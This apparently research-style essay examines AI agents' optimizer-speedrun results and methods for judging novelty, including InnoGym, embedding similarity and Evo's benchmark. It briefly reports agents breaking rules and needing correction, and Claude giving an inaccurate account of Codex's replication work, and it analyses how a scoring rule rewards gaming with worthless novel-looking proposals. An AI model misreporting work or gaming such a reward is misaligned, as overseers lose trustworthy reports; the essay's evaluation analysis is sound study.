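*O* is Muon's usual update, *M* is the momentum matrix, ‖*M*‖ is its largest singular value, and *c* is a setting between 0 and 1. If a direction has strength *r* relative to the strongest, the formula multiplies it by 1 + *c*(1 − *r*). With *c* = 1, the factor is 1 for the strongest direction and 1.5 for a direction half as strong.

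Nilin does this because a direction's effect on the loss depends on its strength in both the gradient and the update. A direction half as strong as the strongest contributes 25% as much to the reduction in loss under ordinary gradient descent, 50% under Muon and 75% under Contra-Muon. Weak directions therefore account for a larger share of the learning under Contra-Muon.

Nilin's note first appeared on 4 May, the day after Claude Code's novelty runs, and the method set a record on the same track. This suggests that simple new changes to Muon could still improve the result at the time of the novelty wave. One of Claude Code's proposals had a similar aim and blended Muon's update with a pseudo-inverse, a matrix in which the weakest directions become the strongest. Its two versions reached 3.2777 and 3.2792, about the same as plain Muon. Nilin's success doesn't show that people are better than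 agents at finding such changes, since nobody counted the human ideas that failed in the same weeks.

The v3 records built even more directly on human work. Nilin's second note, *Radial Brake*, says that Claude Code's 2,930-step entry is based on Nilin's 2,990-step record. That record introduced the radial brake, which at each step halves any increase in a weight matrix's overall size. Both agents' v3 entries include a version of the brake along with Contra-Muon. They also use SOAP, an existing optimizer related to Shampoo, for part of the network.

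Claude Code therefore improved on the human record by 60 steps, or 2%. About 20 of those steps came from removing harmful parts of the recipe and retuning some of the rest.

One critic on X, @vvvincent_c, called the results "overblown and pretty misleading". In posts collected on Trendshift's *PrimeIntellect-ai/experiments-autonomous-speedrunning* (2026), the critic argued that nearly all the improvements came from copying human records and open submissions, and pointed out that Codex's instructions for v3 were to start from four specific human submissions. The critic is mostly right about where the methods came from, and Prime Intellect says much the same. But an agent that only copied would have stopped at 2,990, and both agents found better combinations and settings than the people whose work they used.

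### Other explanations for the failure

The novelty requirement may not account for the whole difference between 2,930 steps and no improvement, because the waves also differed in several other ways.

The most obvious is effort. The novelty wave had 335 of the 10,428 runs, or 3.2%, while v3 alone had 4,135. The difference in runs per idea is probably more important. On 3 May, Claude Code used 71 runs on its 38 written-up ideas, or fewer than two each, while v1 used hundreds to find settings at which a handful of known methods worked well together. Two runs are enough to show that an idea is terrible, but not that a slightly different version of it wouldn't help.

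Settings make a big difference on this track, even for plain Muon. The baseline needed 3,500 steps when the experiment began. The tuned version in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) needs 3,325, and the one in *Hybrid Momentum Methods* needs 3,250. The 3,250-step version has the original baseline's learning rate but four times its weight decay. Tuning alone therefore saved 250 steps, more than twice the saving required of a new mechanism in the write-ups.

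The agents were not good at giving new methods this kind of attention. Prime Intellect saw them tune the settings specific to a new optimizer without first retuning basic ones such as the learning rate. They then dropped promising directions too soon. In v1, for example, they gave up on Shampoo and SOAP, yet both v3 records use SOAP. If the agents could wrongly reject a published method that worked, they could easily have done the same to a new one, with no public submission to prompt them to revisit it.

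Codex also ended some runs before the learning rate had come down. On this track, the loss falls quickly towards the end of training as the learning rate shrinks, so a method that looks worse halfway through can still finish ahead. Stopping early favours methods that learn fast at the start.

The threshold for success may have been too high as well. In a thank-you note written for Prime Intellect's post, Claude Code credited several public submissions with gains of 25 steps each. The agent would have counted all of these as failures under the 100-step threshold in the novelty wave's write-ups. A 25-step gain would also have been very hard to detect with one or two seeds.

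The agents also tried their ideas almost entirely on Muon, and a mechanism can be much more useful with one optimizer than another. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* tests Hyperball, a method that keeps the norm of each weight matrix fixed. With Adam, Hyperball reaches the target in 4,875 steps, while tuned AdamW takes 5,625. With NorMuon, a variant of Muon, it lowers the loss after 3,250 steps only slightly, from 3.2789 to 3.2778. An agent that tested Hyperball only on a Muon variant, with a couple of seeds, might well have discarded it.

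Prime Intellect didn't randomise the order of the waves, which also favoured the later ones. Both v2 and v3 benefited from a cleaned-up harness, the agents' earlier results and newer human submissions. The fairest comparison is between the novelty wave and v1, which both started from the Muon baseline, though v1 had about eight times as many runs.

Prime Intellect also intervened about 100 times across the experiment. Most interventions only checked what an agent was doing, but some corrected rule-breaking, restarted an agent or told it to stop concentrating on one method. An early one clarified that the agents should keep improving on their own records instead of stopping once they had beaten 3,500 steps. Evo notes that the archive doesn't preserve the interventions, so outsiders can't check how much of this help the novelty wave received.

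The agents' own accounts of the experiment aren't reliable. Claude told Prime Intellect that Codex had never repeated a novelty-wave result on another seed. When Prime Intellect pushed back, Claude found that Codex had done so but had named the files differently.

The agents might still have failed under better conditions. They produced plenty of ideas and could turn dozens of them into working code in a day, so neither a lack of ideas nor poor programming explains the result. Prime Intellect suspected that existing submissions had distracted the agents in the spring. But in its closed-book August runs, newer models still found no fundamentally new method. That makes distraction a less likely explanation, though those runs rewarded any improvement and didn't require new ideas.

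The novelty wave is therefore decent evidence that these two models couldn't invent a better optimizer than Muon quickly and with little compute. It is weak evidence about what they could have done with a few thousand runs, and it can't show how much of the gap between the waves came from the novelty requirement. Bakouch has said that the experiment lacked structure and that a proper benchmark would need repeat runs and the same conditions for every model. To isolate the effect of the novelty requirement, organisers would also need to run several copies of each agent under equal conditions and require new ideas from a randomly chosen half.

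## What counts as a new idea

An experiment that requires new ideas from half of its agents needs a rule for deciding which ideas are new. Whether an idea counts as new depends on the earlier work the judge compares it with (the reference set), the date of the comparison, and the level of detail in the judge's descriptions of the ideas.

MuonEq, one of the Muon variants that Prime Intellect's agents used, shows how each of these matters. Chang, Shi and colleagues published the method in *MuonEq* (March 2026). It rescales the rows or columns of the momentum matrix before Muon orthogonalises it. They argued that earlier variants either rescaled the update afterwards or made corrections beforehand that needed much more computation. But *Turbo-Muon* (December 2025) had already introduced a low-overhead rescaling before orthogonalisation, and *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (January 2026) had adjusted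 the momentum for its variance at the same point. Chang and colleagues cite neither paper.

- Reference set: cheap rescaling before orthogonalisation is new compared with the papers that Chang and colleagues cite, but not once Turbo-Muon is on the list.
- Date: the same idea would have been new compared with either list in November 2025.
- Level of description: MuonEq's exact formula is still different from Turbo-Muon's. MuonEq's column version divides each column of *M* by its length, which is the square root of one diagonal entry of *M*ᵀ*M*. Turbo-Muon uses the sum of a whole row of that matrix instead. If the columns are already perpendicular, the two formulas give the same result.

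For its novelty wave, Prime Intellect intended ideas to be compared with the public leaderboard, published papers and the agents' earlier runs. The agents did the checking themselves, so in practice they compared their ideas only with what they found.

### New to the agent or new in history

People often use "new" in two senses without separating them. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. A P-creative idea is also H-creative (for "historical") if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before.

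Boden's example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl's idea was still imaginative. Boden would give her less credit if an adult had been steering the conversation and had already mentioned some of the key ideas.

A benchmark's logs can show that an agent read about a method before trying it, as Claude Code did with MuonEq. But outsiders usually can't find out what was in a language model's training data, so neither the logs nor a closed-book run can show that an idea was new to the agent.

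A benchmark can check historical novelty more easily, because most of the relevant literature is public. Finding an earlier paper proves that an idea is old, but a poor search can miss such a paper. The benchmark therefore tests only whether an idea matches anything in a particular reference set on a particular date. The result is evidence about H-creativity, but it provides little information about how the agent came up with the idea.

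Boden considers P-creativity the more important kind for studying how minds work. It is arguably also more important for measuring an agent's ability, since an agent that rediscovers Muon unaided has shown more talent than one that finds an obscure change nobody had bothered to try. But a company that wants better optimizers gains nothing from an agent rediscovering Muon.

### InnoGym's definition

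Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, turned novelty relative to a reference set into a formula. InnoGym is a benchmark that scores agents separately on performance and novelty. It describes each task by four things, (*P*, *S*, *V*, *D*):

- *P* is the problem, including its instructions, constraints and test data. The agent sees only part of it.
- *S* is the solution space, meaning every program or other answer that an agent could submit. The known solutions form a subset, *S*ₖₙₒwₙ.
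- *V* is the performance measure. For a solution *s*, *V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) × *R*(*s*), where *R* is the score and *C* is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't.
- *D* is the dissimilarity measure. *D*(*s*, *h*) is larger the more the methods behind solutions *s* and *h* differ.

The performance gain *G* is the difference between a solution's performance and the best known performance. The novelty *N* is the distance to the most similar known solution:

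$$G(s) = V(s) - \max_{h \in S_{\text{known}}} V(h), \qquad N(s) = C(s)\cdot \min_{h \in S_{\text{known}}} D(s,h).$$

If a task has no known solutions, a fixed baseline replaces the maximum in *G*, and any valid solution has infinite novelty.

*D* could be any suitable measure, such as a distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each solution). Zhang and colleagues use language models. Codex reads each solution's code and writes a summary and pseudocode. GPT-5 then compares two solutions on six aspects: problem framing, methodology, architecture and implementation, experiment design, algorithm and optimization, and data processing. It rates each difference *d* from 0 (the same) to 4 (completely different), and the average becomes a score out of 100:

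$$D(s,h) = \frac{100}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{d_k(s,h)}{4}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. A task has two known solutions, *h*₁ scoring 70 and *h*₂ scoring 80. An agent submits a valid entry that also scores 80. GPT-5 rates its differences from *h*₁ as 1, 4, 3, 0, 4 and 2, which is 14 out of a possible 24, so the distance is 58.3. The ratings against *h*₂ add up to 16, for a distance of 66.7. The entry's gain is 80 − 80 = 0, and its novelty is the smaller distance, 58.3. The table compares it with three other invented entries:

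| Invented entry | Score | Valid? | Distance to *h*₁ | Distance to *h*₂ | *G* | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different method, equal score | 80 | Yes | 58.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 58.3 |
| Tuned version of *h*₂ | 83 | Yes | 50.0 | 12.5 | +3 | 12.5 |
| Unusual method, poor score | 52 | Yes | 75.0 | 83.3 | −28 | 75.0 |
| Entry that breaks the rules | 90 | No | 70.8 | 62.5 | −80 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues would call the tuned version a performance innovation and the different method with an equal score a conceptual innovation. They count the unusual method with the poor score as unsuccessful exploration. They reserve the term "breakthrough" for methods with both a high gain and high novelty.

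Suppose someone finds an old paper with a third solution that scores 78 and is only 4.2 away from the different method. That entry's novelty falls from 58.3 to 4.2, although neither the entry nor its score has changed. Because *N* is a minimum, adding a known solution can never raise it, so an incomplete reference set can only make entries look more novel than they are. Zhang and colleagues account for dates in the same way, by adding each accepted innovation to the known solutions, so a second agent with the same idea gets little credit.

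InnoGym has a looser standard for new ideas than Prime Intellect's novelty wave because it includes a category for conceptual innovation. Many of Claude Code's proposals in that wave did about as well as plain Muon. Some of them might count as conceptual innovations if plain Muon were the best known solution, but all of them would have a negative gain with the human record in the reference set.

The six aspects also set how detailed the comparison between ideas is, and that level of detail would suit the optimizer track badly because every entry has the same problem, architecture, data and test. If those four aspects each got a 0, even a completely original optimizer would score at most 8 out of 24, or 33.3%. On an open-ended task, an agent could get the same score by processing the data differently and using another validation method.

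### What InnoGym found

InnoGym has 18 tasks, which Zhang and colleagues selected from 197 candidates. The tasks come mostly from scientific and engineering competitions and include recommending products, classifying images of cells and packing circles into a square. All have known solutions with room for improvement.

The main experiment tested three agent harnesses (MLAB, CodeAct and AIDE) on ten tasks. All three used DeepSeek-v3.1 and had three runs per task, each lasting up to 12 hours. No agent beat the best human solution on any task, and on two tasks none produced a valid entry.

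| Harness | Tasks with a valid entry | Average shortfall from the best known score | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | 7 of 10 | 45% | 56.6 |
| CodeAct | 6 of 10 | 69% | 54.9 |
| AIDE | 5 of 10 | 64% | 46.7 |

These averages leave out failed tasks. When Zhang and colleagues counted each failure as zero novelty, the averages fell to 39.6, 32.9 and 23.3, and the differences between harnesses were not statistically significant.

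Solutions with high novelty scores often performed very badly. The highest novelty score, 83.3, went to a CodeAct entry on the cell images that scored about 0.09, while the best human solution scored 99.76. CodeAct came closest to a human record in circle packing, with 2.627 against 2.635, but its novelty score there was only 25. Zhang and colleagues concluded that unreliable implementation held the agents back more than a lack of ideas did. That is plausible, but a broken solution can also look original because competent researchers would not have published anything like it.

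A smaller experiment tested AIDE on three tasks with a prompt to prefer innovative methods. Performance fell on all three. Novelty rose from 33.3 to 58.3 in circle packing and from 54.2 to 58.3 in classifying sleep stages, but fell from 70.8 to 50.0 on the third task. The drop in performance is consistent with the NanoGPT novelty wave. But with only three tasks, the experiment doesn't show that asking for novelty reliably produces it.

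Each of the ten tasks comes with two to five known solutions, so an agent could score highly on novelty by copying a well-known method that isn't among them. The results come from 2025 models, and current agents would probably submit far fewer invalid entries.

### Three thresholds, applied to Muon

A novelty track usually has to turn a comparison like this into a yes or no. It could accept any method that differs from every known solution, require a new mechanism, or require a new mechanism that later researchers adopt. NorMuon and MuonEq show how much the choice of standard matters.

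Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NorMuon*, noticed that Muon's updates still change some neurons much more than others. Each row of a weight matrix holds the weights of one neuron. After orthogonalisation, NorMuon keeps a running average *v*ᵢ of the squared entries in each row of the update *O*, and divides the row by its square root:

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta v_i + (1-\beta)\,\operatorname{mean}_j\!\left(O_{ij}^2\right), \qquad O_i \leftarrow \frac{O_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}.$$

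By default, MuonEq divides each row of the momentum matrix by that row's length before orthogonalising the matrix. The full method also adds a tiny constant to the denominator and rescales the whole update.

The order makes a real difference. Take a momentum matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 1). Exact orthogonalisation turns it into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.97 & -0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.97 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows now have length 1, so NorMuon has nothing to correct and makes the same update as Muon. MuonEq first changes the rows to (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and orthogonalising those gives

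$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.92 & -0.38 \\ 0.38 & 0.92 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In practice, NorMuon does change the update, partly because the Newton–Schulz iteration is inexact and leaves the rows with unequal lengths. *DGA-Muon* (2026) argues that NorMuon's adjustment is merely a by-product of this error. That can't be the whole explanation, because even exact orthogonalisation can't give every row length 1 when a matrix has more rows than columns. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, found that normalising only the square attention matrices had almost no effect, and that nearly all of the gain came from the rectangular matrices in the rest of the network.

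Zhang and Lin also proved that NorMuon can need more steps than Muon in the worst case, by a factor proportional to the number of rows, but NorMuon did better in their language-model training runs. A judge therefore has to decide whether NorMuon contains a new mechanism while researchers are still working out why it helps.

The thresholds give these verdicts:

| Threshold | NorMuon (October 2025) | MuonEq (March 2026) |
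|---|---|---|
| Different from every known solution | Pass | Pass |
| New mechanism | Doubtful | Pass next to NorMuon, doubtful next to Turbo-Muon |
| New mechanism that others adopt | Widely adopted, but the mechanism is doubtful | Used in the speedrun; wider adoption unclear |

On its own, the lowest threshold excludes only exact copies. Both methods pass it easily, but so would Muon with an unusual learning rate.

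NorMuon is doubtful as a new mechanism because Li and colleagues present it as a combination of Muon's orthogonalisation and per-neuron learning rates, an idea they took from the optimizer Adam-mini. A few months earlier, AdaMuon had also rescaled individual entries after orthogonalisation. MuonEq has a better claim to novelty if the judge compares it only with these methods, because it changes the input to the orthogonalisation rather than the output.

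NorMuon has been adopted more widely than MuonEq. Zhang and Lin report that Datadog used it to train its Toto 2.0 forecasting models, that Karpathy's nanochat training code includes a similar normalisation, and that NVIDIA offers it as an option in Megatron Core, its library for training large models. MuonEq was part of both agents' best v2 recipes in Prime Intellect's experiment, but that is only one competition. Even NorMuon would have failed an adoption threshold on the day it came out, so the threshold is useful for historians and for METR's "breakthrough" label, but not for a benchmark that has to score an agent within a week. Adoption also depends as much on usefulness and publicity as on originality.

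A judge could also reject both methods by describing them more generally. *MuonQ* (2026) groups NorMuon, Turbo-Muon and a similar method called Muon+ under one theme, "inserting normalization at different positions". Even the original Muon fits that description, because it scales down the whole momentum matrix before the Newton–Schulz iteration.

The experimental results are a reason to prefer the finer description. When Zhang and Lin trained a model with 1.38 billion parameters, Muon and MuonEq both reached a test loss of 2.3587, while NorMuon reached 2.3442. Chang and colleagues, however, found that MuonEq outperformed Muon at all three model sizes they tried. The results may differ because Zhang and Lin used the more accurate Polar Express iteration, which could leave less for MuonEq to improve. Still, a benchmark that treated NorMuon and MuonEq as the same idea would have ignored a difference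 that affected the test loss in Zhang and Lin's experiment.

### Is all invention recombination?

Any method looks like a combination of old parts if it is broken down far enough. NorMuon combines Muon with Adam-mini, and Muon combines momentum with an old matrix iteration. MuonEq adds row scaling before Muon, and Chang and colleagues trace that kind of scaling to an algorithm from 2001. If recombinations don't count as new, it seems nothing does, but if they do, nearly everything counts. A critic could conclude that any line between these extremes is arbitrary and that a novelty track only measures its judges' taste.

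Ideas commonly reuse old parts, but some combinations are more original than others. Boden treats unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three forms of creativity. The others are exploring an existing style of thinking and transforming it so that previously impossible ideas become possible. She points out that a computer can produce new combinations endlessly, but that it is hard to find ones whose parts are connected in an interesting way.

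MuonEq's combination of row scaling and orthogonalisation has an effect that neither part has alone. Row scaling alone leaves the directions of the rows unchanged, and orthogonalisation alone gives Muon's usual update. Together they produce a different orthogonal matrix, as in the example above. Adding a published momentum schedule to a published optimizer is usually a weaker kind of combination, because each part still has its usual effect.

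Boden also rejects the yes-or-no question and would rather ask "Just how creative is it, and in just which way(s)?" A scale for optimizers could start with changed settings, followed by combinations in which each part keeps its usual role, combinations with a new effect, and entirely new computations. The boundaries between these levels would be conventions, but judges can agree that one optimizer is more original than another without agreeing on the boundaries. Few would consider a 25% higher learning rate more original than MuonEq.

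Organisers can test whether judges apply such a scale consistently by having them rate the same ideas independently. Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on InnoGym's distance measure. They asked which of two programs was further from a reference program, where one was a copy with only superficial changes and the other used a different algorithm or implementation. The model agreed with human programmers in six of eight cases. It also agreed with experts in all three comparisons of published research methods. Eleven cases are too few to establish much, and Zhang and colleagues chose them to have a clear expected answer.

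Judges can agree on whether an idea is new and still be wrong. Two judges who have both missed Turbo-Muon will agree that low-compute rescaling before orthogonalisation was new in March 2026, even though Turbo-Muon had already described it.

A novelty track needs a cut-off to decide which entries count, and some entries will fall close to it. This is a serious problem only if moving the cut-off changes the conclusion. In Prime Intellect's novelty wave, a stricter cut-off would not have changed the result, because none of the accepted ideas worked. A looser one that allowed combinations of published methods would have reversed the result by admitting Claude Code's best recipe from v1.

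## Checking novelty by measuring similarity

The easiest way to apply a novelty cut-off is to have a program measure how closely each proposal resembles earlier work. Researchers often measure the novelty of published papers through citations, for instance by looking for unusual combinations of references. But Chen and Zhang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* that a newly generated idea has no citation history, so the program has to compare the text instead.

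### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a passage. Developers train the network so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In autoresearch-novelty-bench (2026), Evo uses an OpenAI model that turns a description of any length into 3,072 numbers.

Each list can be treated as an arrow, or vector, in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors *a* and *b* point in the same direction:

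$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

The result is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a three-dimensional example, if a proposal has the vector (2, 1, 0) and an earlier run has (1, 2, 0), the top of the fraction is 4 and the bottom is √5 × √5 = 5, so the similarity is 0.8. An earlier run with the vector (0, 1, 2) has a similarity of 0.2 to the proposal. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

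Measuring similarity gives one number for each earlier work, and a novelty check has to combine them. Some systems take the average. *MindFlow* (2026), for example, defines novelty as 1 minus the average similarity to the reference set. That rule can miss an outright copy. Suppose a proposal duplicates one of 100 earlier papers and has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the others. Its average similarity is 0.307, so its novelty is 0.693, almost the same as the 0.7 it would get without the duplicate.

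Using only the closest match avoids this problem, since the duplicate then reduces the novelty to 0. *LigBench* (2026) gives the closest match a weight of 0.6 and the average a weight of 0.4.

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, compared several such rules with human judgement. Three annotators rated 300 attempts by agents at machine-learning tasks on how much each differed from the agent's earlier ones. The distance to the closest earlier attempt had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The average distance had a correlation of 0.50. A GPT-5 judge did better than both, at 0.73.

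### Evo's benchmark, step by step

Evo's benchmark covers 10,380 training runs and 646 idea write-ups from Prime Intellect's spring experiment. It goes back to a moment in that experiment and asks a new agent what to try next:

1. Every run gets a short description. About 6,580 runs take theirs from an idea write-up. For about 3,800 runs with no write-up or notes in the code, a small language model wrote one.
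2. The embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. For each of the two agents and four waves, Evo takes dated snapshots after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the runs. That makes 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 snapshots, of which 16 are for development and 24 for testing.
4. Each snapshot separates the work visible by that date from the improvements still to come. It also records which ideas the agent had already rejected.
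5. The agent under test writes *N* proposals.
6. The program compares each proposal with both pools. A similarity of 0.75 or more counts as a match.

The program then goes down this list and assigns the first outcome that fits:

| Outcome | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | No title, no proposal section, or fewer than 50 characters of text | −1.0 |
| Anticipation | Matches a later improvement | +0.4 to +1.0 |
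| Rediscovery | Matches earlier work | −0.5 to −1.0 |
| Novel but unvalidated | Matches nothing | +0.3 |

An anticipation scores the full 1.0 if it matches a written-up idea on the path to the best result, and 0.4 if it matches an ordinary run that did better than the reference. The penalty for a rediscovery is larger if the agent in the archive had already rejected the idea. It is 0.7 for repeating an idea that had failed and 1.0 for repeating one that an existence check had ruled out.

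The score for the whole set is

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+0.5\,D+0.1\,F,$$

where *s*ᵢ is the score of proposal *i*, *D* is the average cosine distance between pairs of proposals, and *F* is the fraction that are well formed.

Scoring a set this way costs a fraction of a cent and produces the same result every time. Evo also has a hybrid judge, in which a language model reads the matches that the embeddings retrieve.

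The order of the checks matters because a proposal that matches both pools counts as an anticipation. Evo acknowledges that copying earlier work earns credit if that work later ended up on a winning path. The rule is defensible. After v1, for example, a suggestion to revisit SOAP, which the agents had dropped too soon, would have been good advice even though the idea was not new.

The rule also rewards luck. If an agent copied anti-correlation Nesterov from the novelty wave after the method's "neutral" run but before its "improved" one, the agent would apparently get credit for anticipating a success that was probably noise from the random seed.

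### Why distance alone is a poor reward

Suppose one agent submits a mixed set of three proposals. One anticipates a later record, one matches nothing, and one repeats an earlier run. Another agent proposes to reverse the rows of every tenth update, skip weight decay on prime-numbered steps, and swap the momentum of two blocks halfway through training. These three ideas are well formed and match nothing, but they are worthless. With invented but plausible distances between the proposals, the scores are:

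| | Mixed set | Three worthless ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of proposal scores | 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Average distance, *D* | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Diversity bonus, 0.5 × *D* | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| Validity term, 0.1 × *F* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.075 | 1.275 |

The worthless ideas score higher even before the diversity bonus. The mixed set could overtake them only if its average distance were more than 0.2 larger than theirs, which is unlikely because sensible proposals for improving Muon tend to have more in common than arbitrary ones.

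An agent that understood the rule would therefore avoid sensible proposals. Suppose a sensible idea has probability *p* of anticipating a record and otherwise repeats earlier work. Its expected score is *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), which exceeds the safe 0.3 only if *p* is above 53%. If the idea could at best match an ordinary improved run, worth 0.4, *p* would have to be above 89%.

A simple fix is to give unmatched ideas no points until someone has tested them. The mixed set would then score 0.775 and the worthless set 0.375. But a good idea that nobody tried later would also get no points beyond its share of the bonuses.

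Distance from earlier work is not a good guide to usefulness in practice either. Bhushan and colleagues compared agents' solutions with those of human medal winners on ten machine-learning competitions. Measured against the public human solutions, the agents' solutions were more novel than the medal winners' but performed worse.

### What 87% accuracy means

Evo chose the threshold of 0.75 by trying a range of values on 78 labelled cases. At 0.75, the program classified 68 of the 78 correctly (87%). With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 78% to 93%. The 87% is also probably a little too high, because Evo measured it on the same cases it used to choose the threshold.

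A more serious problem is that some of the cases were probably easy. Evo generated them from earlier runs, later runs, paraphrases, other parts of the archive and malformed stubs. The program rejects a malformed stub without comparing it with anything, and an unaltered copy of an earlier description has a similarity of 1. A program could get 68 right by handling 58 easy cases perfectly and guessing correctly on half of the other 20. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence that 0.75 separates a new optimizer from an old one described differently.

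The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. *EvoGens* (Li, Tu et al., 2026) used a small general-purpose model and counted an idea as novel if its similarity to its closest match was below 0.4. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had to use a threshold of 0.96 because SPECTER2, a model trained on scientific papers, gave AI texts similarities between 0.91 and 0.98. Raising that threshold only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.965, increased the ratio between the scores of Jiang's two idea-generating systems from 1.1 to 3.8.

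Even with one model, a fixed threshold gets stricter as the reference set grows. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the distance to the nearest earlier papers shrinks automatically as their number grows, so it compares papers only within the same year. In Evo's benchmark, the first snapshot of Codex's v3 wave comes after about 310 of its runs and the last after about 2,770. The same proposal is more likely to match something in the larger pool, so a falling score over a wave wouldn't prove that an agent was running out of ideas.

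### How text comparison goes wrong

A similarity check can miss an old mechanism described in new words. "Divide each row of the momentum matrix by its length" and "multiply the momentum on the left by a diagonal matrix of inverse row norms" describe the same operation but share few words.

In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested ten novelty systems by changing the reference set and checking whether a paper's score moved in the right direction. The novelty score from a measure based on the closest embedding fell for every paper when they added an exact copy to the reference set, and for 99% of papers when they added a paraphrase. But when they scattered a quarter of a paper's claims across several other papers, the score fell in only 66% of cases, where chance would give about half.

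Real precedents were even harder to detect. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the reference set lowered the novelty score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, some other paper was already closer, so the score didn't change. The work the reviewer named was typically only the eighth closest. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the eighth paper also flags the seven closer ones.

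The opposite error is matching different mechanisms because their descriptions are similar. For example, one-sentence descriptions of NorMuon and MuonEq could differ only in the word "before" or "after". This error is especially likely on the optimizer track, where nearly every description mentions Muon, momentum and orthogonalisation.

Machine-written descriptions add errors. For the 3,800 runs without notes, the model had only each run's abbreviated name and the start of its log. It described a run called muon-mu05 as having a momentum factor of 0.05, but the real value was almost certainly 0.5, since Claude Code launched the run as a control for a proposal that used 0.5. For another run, the model wrote "Muon variant with unspecified hyperparameters". That description doesn't mention any mechanism, so a later proposal could repeat the run exactly and still look new.

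The last problem is that the reference set is incomplete. Evo's catalogue contains only the two agents' runs, so a published optimizer that neither agent had tried counts as novel. The agent under test also starts with only the goal and the wave's rules, so it can lose points for repeating an experiment it was never shown. It doesn't get the earlier files because the archive doesn't record when each was created, and showing them could reveal later work.

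### Scoring proposals against later work

Dated snapshots are meant to solve the problem of unusual but worthless ideas by showing whether a similar idea later worked. Jiang did the same for research papers. Two systems, both using the model Llama-3.3-70B, generated 200 ideas that were supposed to rely on knowledge from before June 2023. Jiang compared these ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea's score depended on the citations and publication venue of the best paper it matched, and an idea with no match scored zero. A later paper matched 81% of the ideas from the system that searched the earlier literature, compared with 42% from the system that did not.

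This is some evidence that the method can distinguish informed proposals from vague ones. But it favours ideas that other researchers were likely to have anyway, which Jiang calls conformity bias. An unusual idea that nobody pursued within 30 months scores the same as a bad one.

The method also fails if the agent has already seen the papers it is supposed to anticipate. Llama-3.3-70B's training data ran to December 2023, six months past Jiang's cut-off, so the model could have seen the first six months of those papers. Jiang wrongly describes this gap as a safety margin. One of the successes Jiang highlights matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023.

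Evo's benchmark has a similar weakness because the agent under test may search the web, where it can now find Prime Intellect's archive and the records that followed each snapshot. A fair test would need to run without web access and use a model trained before May 2026, a condition that fewer models will meet as time goes on.

Even without leaks, the program has to recognise a later version of an idea, and embeddings are not especially good at this. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the content of future papers, then had experts rank the predictions by similarity to the real ones. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, embedding distances from a model designed for comparing papers agreed with the experts at 0.35. The experts agreed with each other at 0.53, and a language-model judge agreed with them at 0.57.

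Liu and Zhai found a related weakness. A paper should seem less novel when compared with later papers, since some of them build on it. But the closest-embedding measure gave only 42% of papers a lower novelty score against later work than against the most recent earlier work. The problem may be milder in Evo's archive, because the same two agents produced the later runs within days and probably used much the same vocabulary.

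### Comparing code and behaviour

A novelty check could avoid misleading descriptions by comparing the code itself, but similar code can implement different algorithms. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) gives the example of two programs that plan a route through a set of cities. One always goes to the nearest unvisited city and the other to the farthest. The programs differ in a single function name, and a comparison of their code structure gives a similarity of 1.0.

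Zhang and Lu's alternative, BehaveSim, runs both programs from the same starting point and records every intermediate solution. It then aligns the two sequences, allowing one program to move faster than the other, and adds up the distances *d* between aligned solutions. For sequences *X* and *Y*, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{Sim}(X,Y)=1-\frac{\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}d(x_i,y_j)}{\min(|X|,|Y|)},$$

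where π is an alignment and |*X*| is the number of solutions in *X*. The final figure is an average over many problems and starting points.

They tested several measures on four types of program pairs. These are the average similarities for a code embedding (Jina), a comparison of final outputs, and BehaveSim:

| Pair of programs | Code embedding | Final output | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code, different steps, same output | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
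| Similar code, different steps, different output | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Different code, same steps, same output | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different code, different steps, same output | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The code embedding gave its highest similarity scores to programs that only looked alike, and a lower score to programs that did the same thing. BehaveSim ranked the pairs correctly. Recording the value of every variable during the run didn't help, because the extra detail obscured the steps that mattered. The test favours BehaveSim, since Zhang and Lu chose the pairs to show differences in behaviour.

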